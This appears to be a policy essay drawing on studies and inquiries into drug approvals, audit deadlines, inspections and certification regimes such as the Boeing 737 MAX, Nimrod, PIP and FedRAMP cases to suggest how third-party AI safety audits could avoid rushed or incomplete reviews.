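The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. It had no time limit for these reviews until 1992. Under a law Congress passed that year, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and the FDA aims to finish 90% of reviews by a deadline. The deadline for a standard drug started at 12 months and has been 10 months since 1997. For a "priority" drug, such as the first treatment for a disease, it is six months. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

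*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. The table gives the results for standard drugs, relative to a common baseline of 1.

| Month of review | No deadline | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
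|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When the deadline moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. The new deadline very likely caused this shift, since Congress's choice of date doesn't determine when a drug is ready for approval. However, the figures for the 10-month deadline are noisy, and the drop just after it could be due to chance. The pattern is clearer for priority drugs, which were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about a twelfth as likely in the eighth as in the sixth.

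The average review time also fell, from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Some of this improvement probably came from the extra reviewers that the fees paid for.

Researchers disagree more about whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of the drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline turned out to have severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black-box" warning, the most prominent kind of warning on a US drug label.

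The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. He published his raw data and new figures, which showed problems with 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 5% of 226 others.

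The correction left the gap at about ten percentage points. But these percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few mistakes could change the result substantially. If four of the 13 did not belong there, the rate near the deadline would fall from 15% to 10%.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease each one treats, how new the treatment was, whether it had priority status and how experienced the company was. The table compares drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the 95% ranges are calculated from the paper's estimates and standard errors.

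| What happened after approval | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 | 1.2–8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5–32 |
| A form or dose of the drug left the market | 1.5 | 0.8–2.9 |

The ranges are wide because few drugs have serious problems. Near-deadline approvals look riskier, but the figure of 6.9 is imprecise. The study also shares a lead author and many drugs with the 2008 study, so it isn't an independent replication.

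The main objection is that drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier from the start. Reviewers might approve an obviously safe drug early and argue about a doubtful one until the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, and the link to safety problems largely remained. However, they could match drugs only on recorded traits, which usually don't include a reviewer's private doubts.

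If deadlines do cause the problems, the damage may happen at the end of the review, when the FDA typically settles a drug's label, including its warnings. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about rushing this step. The FDA was also less likely to consult an outside advisory committee about drugs with a deadline than about earlier ones. An AI audit could be vulnerable at the same stage, because auditors who have finished their tests still need time to discuss odd results, consult specialists and decide which conditions to attach to a release.

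### Deadlines that nobody imposed

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found a similar pattern where no formal deadline applied. It used data on drug approvals in the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If regulators spread approvals evenly over the year, about 8% would come in December. The actual share was 15% in the US and 21% elsewhere. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months and before holidays. They rose before Thanksgiving in the US but not abroad, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the US or Europe.

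Cohen and colleagues know of no yearly quota ending in December at any of these regulators. They think regulators want to finish pending work before a break. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The link was stronger for December approvals in years when regulators had approved relatively few drugs before then and may have felt behind.

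The researchers checked whether December drugs were harder to assess and found they were no more novel than others. Companies also didn't seem to time their applications to get a hasty December review. But reports of side effects are an imperfect measure of safety, because widely used drugs produce more of them.

This is useful support for Carpenter's argument because it covers a different kind of deadline and several other countries. But it doesn't directly replicate his results, and Cohen and colleagues cite Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple (2008) and Schick and colleagues (2017), who question how robust those results are.

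Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They can't say whether patients would be better off without the rush, because if the regulator is normally too cautious, rushing may also save lives by getting good drugs approved sooner. An AI developer could make the same argument for a fast release. Even so, there is no good reason to lower the standard only for products that happen to come up for approval in December.

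### Earlier deadlines for company accounts

From 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required many listed companies to file their annual reports sooner. A second change cut the deadline for the largest companies from 75 to 60 days after the end of the financial year. Auditors have to finish before the company files, so they could lose time too.

*Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (Lambert, Jones and colleagues, 2017) studied how these changes affected earnings quality, which is roughly how well a company's reported profit reflects its real performance. Earnings quality fell after the deadlines moved, but only at companies where the time between the end of the year and the audit report actually became shorter. A 60-day deadline did not require faster work from auditors who already finished in 50 days.

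That detail makes the result more convincing, because a general decline in accounting standards should also have affected companies whose audits took as long as before. Among the companies subject to the new deadlines, the effect was larger at the smaller ones. It was also larger after the first change than after the second. The researchers also surveyed 32 retired audit partners, whose answers suggest that time pressure makes it harder to obtain and judge complex valuations, such as the price of an asset that rarely sells.

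The main weakness is that the companies' own accountants lost the same days, so lower earnings quality could mean that accountants made more mistakes, that auditors caught fewer, or both. The SEC was also enforcing other reforms at the time, which may have affected some companies more than others.

The lesson for AI audits is to check whether a deadline allows enough time for the work. A six-week limit is harmless if a good audit takes four weeks. Anthropic's original three-month testing interval seems to have been too short for the work.

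### Does workload lower quality?

Even without a formal deadline, a person with a long list of cases must ration time and attention. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food-safety inspections, in which an inspector may visit several kitchens in a day. The sample includes 5,328 first visits of the day and 3,618 second visits, according to the paper's online supplement.

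Inspectors cited about 3.2% fewer violations with each successive visit of the day, as The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports. At that rate, an inspector's fourth visit would produce about 9% fewer citations than the first (1 − 0.968³). Inspectors also cited about 5.1% fewer violations when a visit was likely to keep them at work past the end of their shift.

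These figures don't directly measure missed violations, because nobody knows how many violations there were. If inspectors visit the dirtiest kitchens first, citations will fall during the day even if they stay equally strict. That explanation fits the end-of-shift result less well, since a kitchen preparing for dinner seems unlikely to be cleaner than one in mid-morning.

Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations at a place when the one they had visited just before had poor or worsening compliance. An AI auditor who has just finished with a careless developer might judge the next one more harshly, and one who has read 200 harmless transcripts may skim the next. If two auditors are already going to read the same transcripts, they could read them in opposite orders, so that each is fresh for the transcripts the other reads when tired.

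Patent examiners face much greater time pressure. Frakes and Wasserman report an average of 19 hours per application. Each promotion cuts an examiner's time per application by 10–15%, and examiners at the highest level get about half as long as those at the lowest. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of these promotions.

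Frakes and Wasserman studied 1.4 million patent applications and found that examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents after promotion. They also found evidence that the additional patents were of below-average quality. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that examiners at GS-14, a senior grade, had a 29% higher grant rate than those at GS-7, a junior grade.

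Experience is the obvious alternative explanation. Written Description (2014), a patent law blog, mentions earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat in which more experienced examiners granted more patents. Simply comparing senior and junior examiners can't separate experience from time pressure, so the 29% gap probably overstates or understates the effect of time alone. Following the same examiners over time helps separate the two, because experience builds gradually while the time allowance drops with each promotion. But a promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the examiner's work.

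Less scrutiny leads to more grants partly because examiners must presume that an application deserves a patent unless they find a reason to reject it. If they run out of time to find one, the applicant gets the patent. An AI audit similarly favors the developer if the auditors list only the problems they found, because three days and three months of testing can produce the same clean report. A better report would separate "we tested this and found no problem" from "we ran out of time".

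A deadline for one group of companies can also delay audits for others. *Unexpected Consequences* found that companies not covered by the SEC's new deadlines waited longer for their audits when their auditors had many clients who were covered. The queue model predicts similar delays at any audit firm near its capacity. If the first Illinois audits all fall due in 2028, a small developer that wants a voluntary audit that year might have trouble getting one.

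This spillover also complicates research. In the invented example of large and small companies, the auditors might neglect small clients to meet the deadline for large ones. Errors would then rise at both, and subtracting the rise at small companies from the rise at large ones would understate the damage.

### Do extra checks pay for the delay?

Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after a series of American accounting scandals, requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. For many companies, an outside auditor has to examine those controls too. This made audits longer. Ettredge, Li and Sun (2006) found an increase in the 2004 financial year, when many companies first had to comply. Pizzini, Lin and Ziegenfuss (2014), in *The Impact of Internal Audit Function Quality and Contribution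 on Audit Delay*, also describe a significant increase.

The first year may not represent the long-run effect, because companies had to document controls they had never written down before. The initial increase in delay also coincided with the SEC's earlier filing dates. Auditors had more to check and, at some clients, fewer days to do it, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Pizzini and colleagues point out that a company's internal auditors can keep controls in good order and help the external auditors.

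The extra checks did identify companies with less reliable accounts. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation* (Ashbaugh Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2006) examined accruals, which are income and costs recorded before or after the cash changes hands. Accruals involve estimates, so careless or dishonest accounting tends to affect them. Companies that reported weak controls had less reliable accruals than companies that reported none. When auditors confirmed that a company had fixed its weaknesses, its accruals improved compared with those of companies that hadn't fixed theirs.

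This suggests that readers can learn something about the accounts themselves from a control audit, but it doesn't prove that the audit caused the improvement. A company that fixes its controls may have just hired a better finance director, who would have improved the accounts anyway. It's also unclear whether the benefit was worth the delay, since nobody has measured both in the same units.

In a control audit of an AI developer, auditors might check whether anyone can launch a model without the risk team's approval. The accounting evidence is some reason to expect that companies with such gaps also have worse results, such as models released with unsolved safety problems. Researchers would need to test that link, because a weak approval process doesn't cause harm if every model happens to be safe.

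### Does a longer report tell readers more?

For a long time, most UK audit reports gave only an opinion on the accounts. In 2013 the accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), began requiring auditors of large listed companies to describe the main risks of serious error. Auditors also had to explain materiality, which is how big an error must be to matter.

In *Extended auditor's reports* (2016), the FRC reviewed 278 reports from the second year and welcomed their more detailed descriptions of risks and clearer accounts of what the auditors found. This shows that the reports contained more information, but investors might already have known it.

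If an audit report tells investors something new and important, they should react when it comes out, and researchers can look for that reaction in share trading. *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) compared companies that moved to the expanded report with companies that kept the old format, over four years around the change. It found no evidence of a significant effect on investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality.

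Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson tested three explanations for this. They found no sign of a delayed reaction over a longer period, which would have suggested that investors needed more time to absorb the reports. They also found that the risks were relevant to a company's value. Their evidence supported the third explanation, that investors had already learned about these risks from other sources. Miguel Minutti-Meza came to a similar view, saying in *Extended audit reports*, an ICAEW interview, that the current system isn't producing additional information. He co-wrote the study with Gutierrez, so this is not independent support.

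A UK study described by Compliance Week had more favourable results. After the change, companies reported fewer abnormal accruals and were less likely to narrowly meet or beat analysts' forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated profits. The study found no significant increase in audit costs or in the time auditors took. One suggested reason for the better reporting is that auditors who must write publicly about a problem have more leverage over managers who don't want to fix it.

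The two sets of results partly conflict, because Gutierrez and colleagues found no clear improvement in audit quality, though their test may have been too weak to detect a modest one. The effect of the auditor's report is also hard to isolate, because UK companies' audit committees had to start publishing fuller reports around the same time. Still, the findings on investors and on accruals can both be right, because a report can put pressure on managers before publication and still contain nothing that surprises investors afterwards.

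Investors in large listed companies can draw on analysts, news coverage and years of accounts. Outsiders know much less about a frontier model before its release, so they could learn more from a detailed audit report than investors do. But the report would have to contain new information, even if only one line in which the auditors report that they couldn't reproduce a key test. Ten pages that repeat the developer's system card would add little.

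### How closely do these cases resemble a model release?

Drug approval is probably the closest match to AI safety audits. In both cases, experts examine a complex product before the public gets it, they depend heavily on evidence from the company that wants to sell it, and some of the harm may appear only years later. But the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, while most AI auditors can't stop a launch and may need the company's goodwill to get access again. Deadline pressure could therefore be worse for AI auditors than for the FDA's reviewers.

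A company that announces its launch date before the audit ends also puts pressure on its auditors. Most American listed companies do something similar by publishing their annual earnings before their auditors have finished. *An Investigation of Auditors’ Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* tested the effect in a controlled experiment with audit partners and senior managers. The auditors were less likely to recommend a correction when the earnings were already public, apparently because they had begun to adopt the goals of the company's management.

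The effect disappeared when the board's audit committee took an active part in accounting questions and contacted the auditors on its own initiative. This suggests that AI developers could wait to announce a date until the auditors have reached a conclusion, and that a board committee could speak to the auditors directly while there is still time to act on what they say. The experiment used financial auditors, so it doesn't show how well either precaution would work with a billion-dollar product launch at stake.

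The studies of deadlines and workload all suggest that checkers with less time let more through. But none supports giving auditors unlimited time. FDA reviews took much longer before the agency had deadlines, and a tighter SEC deadline did no visible harm where auditors could already meet it.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators could spread approvals more evenly or give some drugs from busy periods a second review before final approval. An AI developer could adopt the second idea by having a new reviewer check any approval that arrives in the last two days before a planned launch. This would add little work if few approvals came that late, and if many did, the company would learn that its schedule was too tight.

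Developers could also publish the dates when auditors got access, when they finished their work and when the model went on sale. Researchers could then compare rushed releases with others, as Carpenter did for drugs. They would need about 140 releases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference in problem rates as large as 15% against 5%. Twelve developers with three major releases a year each would take almost eight years to produce that many, even if exactly half of the releases were rushed. Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying more frequent problems, such as safeguards that users break within a month.

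## Certification and authorisation regimes: four case histories

Studies of many reviews, like those of rushed drug approvals, rarely show how a particular flaw got past reviewers. Official inquiries into disasters often do, because investigators can demand emails and question staff. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on an airliner model that crashed twice in five months, drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

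Case histories like this one can show how a review fails, but not how often. Planes that fly safely don't get 18-month inquiries, so a weakness that looks decisive after a crash may also be common in reviews that worked. The process that passed the 737 MAX had a good record overall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an assessment by experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, credits it with a major role in keeping fatal airliner crashes to about one in every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. Unlike the original reviewers, investigators also know in hindsight which emails mattered.

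### Boeing 737 MAX: nobody had the whole picture

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Its review of Boeing's 737 MAX took nearly five years, from the application in June 2012 to the certificate in March 2017.

American law lets the FAA delegate parts of this work to the manufacturer. Boeing employees called authorised representatives checked the plane on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, or about 87%.

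The 737 MAX was an update of an older plane, so reviewers had to assess only the parts Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA and Boeing followed this rule, and that it worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address changes that added up or interacted.

One of the changes was flight-control software called MCAS. The MAX's new engines sat further forward and higher than the old ones, which tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres. When a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

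MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speed and to move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, so it redesigned MCAS to work at those speeds too and to move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees.

A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019. In both cases, a faulty sensor made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. All 346 people on the two planes died.

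Different people at the FAA had different pieces of information about MCAS. Boeing described the software in two certification plans, one for the tail controls and one for the autopilot. According to Courthouse News, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes to MCAS, while the engineers responsible for certifying the plane did not. The table combines this with findings from the House committee and the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

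| FAA staff | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Certification engineers | Boeing's early account of MCAS as a change to an existing system, active only in limited conditions | The 2016 changes |
| Flight-test staff | The 2016 changes | That a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator |
| The official who agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Boeing's claim that MCAS worked only far outside normal flight | That Boeing's managers had just approved the stronger version |
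| The board that assessed pilot training | A draft manual without MCAS | How MCAS really worked |

The pilot called the result of the 2012 simulator test "catastrophic". Boeing cited the test in an internal document that it updated six times between 2015 and 2018. The company never told the FAA, though no rule specifically required it to.

Some of the confusion was deliberate. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system. They checked this plan with an authorised representative, who was supposed to protect the FAA's interests but agreed to it.

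Boeing denies that it hid anything. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and described it as new, that they had shared the expanded design, and that FAA staff had observed the system working in test flights. Most of this can be true without contradicting the inquiries, because a company can disclose each fact to some official without giving any one official enough to put them together.

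The paperwork should have made up for this, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't updated some of the certification plans and safety analyses after the redesign. The certification file contained 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the plane, but none was specifically about MCAS. The review team believed that FAA staff would probably have required an issue paper on MCAS if they had fully understood the software, and that the paper would probably have exposed the danger.

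The FAA at first kept the right to approve both main safety analyses covering MCAS. It delegated one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the other that needed corrections, and in the same step delegated the final approval. The plane was certified in March. As in drug reviews, the last few weeks before approval seem to be a bad time to loosen a check.

#### What the inquiries blamed

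The House report, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, as well as an FAA it considers captured by the company it regulated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review is less critical of delegation. It notes that most aviation authorities delegate work and concludes that the amount of delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. It found too few specialists in the FAA office, some with little experience of key parts of the plane, and signs of undue pressure on Boeing staff who did certification work.

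The crashes alone can't settle this disagreement. If the FAA also delegates most of the work on planes that turn out to be safe, a high share of delegated work doesn't by itself explain the crashes. But delegation may have made it harder for the FAA to notice what it didn't understand. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked by email whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, yet the plane still went into service with that flaw.

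The inquiries largely agree that following the rules wasn't enough. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in a 2021 review that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, yet the FAA seriously misunderstood MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA checked whether the way Boeing had presented MCAS violated its rules. In a draft report, it found no violations but concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment. A compliance audit might well have passed the 737 MAX, because the main failures were gaps in the rules.

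Reused work also played a part. Boeing had already put a form of MCAS on a military tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the tail only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The MAX version had none of these protections. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough whether they suited the MAX. Financial auditors who start from last year's working papers face a similar risk, and so would an AI developer that copied a safety case from its previous model.

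#### What changed

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Before the crashes, the US Congress had been trying to simplify certification, but afterwards it turned to oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, passed in 2020, limits delegation, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and provides for an expert review of delegated programmes. It also adds whistleblower protections and requires manufacturers to have safety management systems, AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports. Congress has since extended parts of the act and added annual training for manufacturers' staff who do delegated work, according to FAA testimony.

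The FAA also added a review layer, in which a board of independent experts in safety, aircraft systems and flight testing evaluated the redesign of MCAS (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). According to a library guide from Union College, such boards look for new features that could be catastrophic if they failed, ask whether similar systems have caused problems on other aircraft, and check whether the right FAA offices took part and whether FAA specialists reviewed every major issue. This is a better use of an extra layer than repeating the earlier checks, because the board looks for issues that none of the other reviewers covered.

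An extra layer doesn't guarantee independence, though. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that, while the FAA was deciding whether the plane could fly again, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation's inspector general made in 2021, but the inspector general's office still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on changed products, which let reviewers look at each change without assessing the whole plane.

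Something similar could easily happen at an AI developer. Suppose one team of auditors tests a model in March, before it can run its own code. A second team checks the filters in April. In May the company lets the model run code, and tells only the security team. Every report is accurate, but nobody has assessed the system that customers get. To prevent this, one named auditor could keep a list of all changes since the first test and decide which results to recheck. That would probably take a few hours per change, far less than repeating the audit.

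### Nimrod: a safety case that missed the hazard

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had touched something hot in a part of the plane that had no fire protection and that the crew couldn't reach, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

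The aircraft had a safety case, as military regulations introduced in September 2002 required. One of its purposes was to find hazards like this. Three organisations shared the work between 2001 and 2005, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the inquiry's findings. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

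*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that this design had failed at every stage, although it looks strong, with an author, a customer and an outside expert. In passages quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the inquiry called the safety case "riddled with errors" and said that it had missed the key dangers.

According to the defence news site Bruxelles2 (2009), the inquiry's main explanation was that everyone assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Those involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still marked open and 30% unclassified, while giving the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

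The three organisations seem to have acted like reviewers who copy each other's verdicts, so their signatures made the safety case look more reliable than it was. A fourth signature would have helped only if the signer had examined the aircraft or the evidence.

A long record without accidents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an aircraft has a fault that will cause a fatal fire once in every 20,000 flights on average. The chance of flying 20,000 times without a fire is:

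(1 − 1/20,000)^20,000 ≈ 37%

So a fleet could easily have a clean record of that length and still be dangerous. AI developers have much shorter records, for models and safeguards that keep changing.

In November 2004, before the crash and while the safety case was still in preparation, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The inquiry said this should have been a "wake up call". Such an event can lead to changes in a safety case only if someone has the job of reopening it. An AI developer could decide in advance which incidents would require reopening its safety case, such as a user getting past a filter assumed to be reliable in the safety case.

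The inquiry criticised ten people by name at the ministry and the two companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports BAE's reply that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. Even if BAE is right, that doesn't excuse the errors in the safety case, which the inquiry could see in the documents themselves.

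The ministry accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement on the government's response, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed a new independent military airworthiness authority, a new structure of "duty holders" and a new approach to safety cases.

The inquiry wanted safety documents to be shorter. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, by Risktec, a consultancy that works on such documents, lists the six qualities the inquiry proposed: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" matters most for AI audits, because people who write a safety case for their own system are more likely than a paid contractor to know where the case is weak. They may also be more attached to it, so someone else still has to look for flaws in the argument.

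Shorter documents would probably speed up an audit, and in this case they might also have improved it. Unfinished work is harder to overlook in 20 pages than in several thick volumes. But a short document can leave out a bad result, so auditors would still need access to the evidence behind it. They could pick five claims at random and trace each one to a test log or the system itself.

### PIP: announced visits and hidden silicone

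Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, faked its product, whereas the Nimrod inquiry described careless work by BAE and QinetiQ but no fakery. PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents, and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women around the world.

In the European Union, private firms called notified bodies check high-risk medical devices before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the firm. PIP's notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, examined the company's design documents and quality system. It visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and November 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or tested an implant.

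French regulators exposed the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

More visits of the same kind would probably not have helped, because PIP could prepare for each one. A surprise visit or a check of the invoices might have helped. The invoices would have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. Suppose a company makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each. It needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only ten, an auditor could work out in an afternoon that the implants contain something else.

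AI auditors can make a similar comparison. If a developer's chips ran for ten million hours in a year and its declared training runs, tests and customer services account for only seven million, the auditors should ask what the other three million were for. The extra hours may have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments. Because the check doesn't depend on the company's description of its own models, it is much harder to cheat than a document review.

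In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, under the old rules, notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A certifier could therefore follow the rules and still miss this kind of fraud if nothing made it suspicious.

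#### Stricter rules and a long queue

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make surprise visits at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and began to apply in May 2021, made such visits compulsory but lowered the minimum frequency to once every five years. It also requires auditors to test samples and manufacturers to provide more clinical evidence. Every notified body had to apply for a new designation.

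All this increased the work per device just as the number of firms allowed to do it fell. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. That left about 6,100 applications without a certificate, although manufacturers will have withdrawn some and notified bodies will have refused others. Certification commonly took 13 to 18 months. Notified bodies complained that many applications were incomplete, so they were not responsible for all of the delay.

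The EU responded in 2023 by letting many devices with old certificates stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Without this extension, hospitals might have lost devices they needed, but it also delayed the benefit of the stricter checks for patients. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, partly by ending the fixed five-year limit on certificates.

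The EU changed the evidence requirements, the audits and the auditors' own licences together, and a surprise visit every five years is a small part of the total work, so this case does not show that surprise visits caused the backlog. Surprise visits and invoice checks target the fraud that PIP committed, and the EU could have added either with much less delay than the whole package caused. The size of the queue also does not measure how many frauds the new system prevents. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how often notified bodies find serious violations on surprise visits compared with announced ones.

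A government that introduces audits of AI developers could avoid some of this queue by licensing auditors a year or two before the first audits are due and starting with the companies whose models are most dangerous.

### FedRAMP: replacing documents with automated checks

FedRAMP, a US programme that began in 2011, authorises cloud computing services for use by federal agencies. It was meant to speed up security reviews by having one thorough review serve every agency, so that a company wouldn't need a separate one for each.

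On FedRAMP's traditional route, a company writes a security plan that can run to hundreds of pages. For a service that handles moderately sensitive data, the plan must describe how the company meets more than 300 security requirements, which cover matters such as who can log in and how backups are stored. An independent assessor paid by the company tests these claims. An agency then decides whether to accept the risk of using the service, and FedRAMP staff review the whole package before other agencies reuse it.

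Reviewers at each of these layers can send the documents back, and the company can have trouble finding an agency willing to go first. The process often took a year or more. Meanwhile the service kept changing, so parts of the plan could be out of date by the time the last reviewer read it.

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a redesign called 20x, under which companies show that they meet a shorter list of security goals, using automatically generated evidence where possible. For example, instead of writing several pages on how it encrypts customers' data, a company can run a program that checks every storage system each night and records the result. Reviewers have less to read and can see whether the encryption still works months later. FedRAMP first tried 20x on services with low security needs, and companies in the trial did not need an agency to sponsor them.

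The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, reported in 2025 that waits for its final review had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. Much of the improvement came on the traditional route, where staff cleared a backlog, rather than through 20x. The figure also excludes the months that a company spends preparing. It is therefore a better guide to the effect of clearing a backlog than to the effect of automated evidence.

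Much less is known about quality. Faster authorisations are an improvement only if the services are at least as secure, and the number of authorisations doesn't measure security. Automated checks should be better than documents at catching a control that someone has switched off, but they may be worse at catching problems in anything left out of the check. If a company forgets to list one of its storage systems, the nightly program will report that everything on the list is encrypted, while the forgotten system could still be open to attackers.

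AI audits could divide the work in the same way, with software confirming that a filter is running and people judging whether it is good enough. If the automated checks save a team three weeks of reading, the auditors could use some of that time for these judgements.

FedRAMP could test whether 20x, the faster route, is as good as the old one by choosing 30 services at random from those that passed it and giving each a full traditional assessment. The assessors should not have seen the automated results. If they found few serious weaknesses, agencies would have good reason to trust the shorter process. If they found many, FedRAMP could use the results to decide which checks to add.

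## Inspectors who stay on site or return to the same firm

An inspector who works at a site every day can notice what an annual audit or an automated check would miss, such as staff ignoring an alarm at night. But the inspector also gets to know the staff and may come to trust their explanations. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have long posted people inside the organisations they oversee. Their experience is probably the best guide to how embedded assessors, like those Amodei has proposed for Anthropic, might fare after months or years at an AI developer.

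### How nuclear resident inspectors work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Each site has at least two resident inspectors, who work full time from an office there (NRC, *Resident Inspector*). According to the NRC's background page on the programme, they read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, ask staff about safety concerns, and check that the company has fixed the problems it identified. When something goes wrong, they make the NRC's first assessment.

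NRC regulations require a plant to give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. This lets inspectors make surprise checks. At plants that make nuclear fuel, resident inspectors should spend at least 50 hours a year inspecting at night, on weekends or on holidays, and avoid a predictable pattern (NRC, *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program*, 2026).

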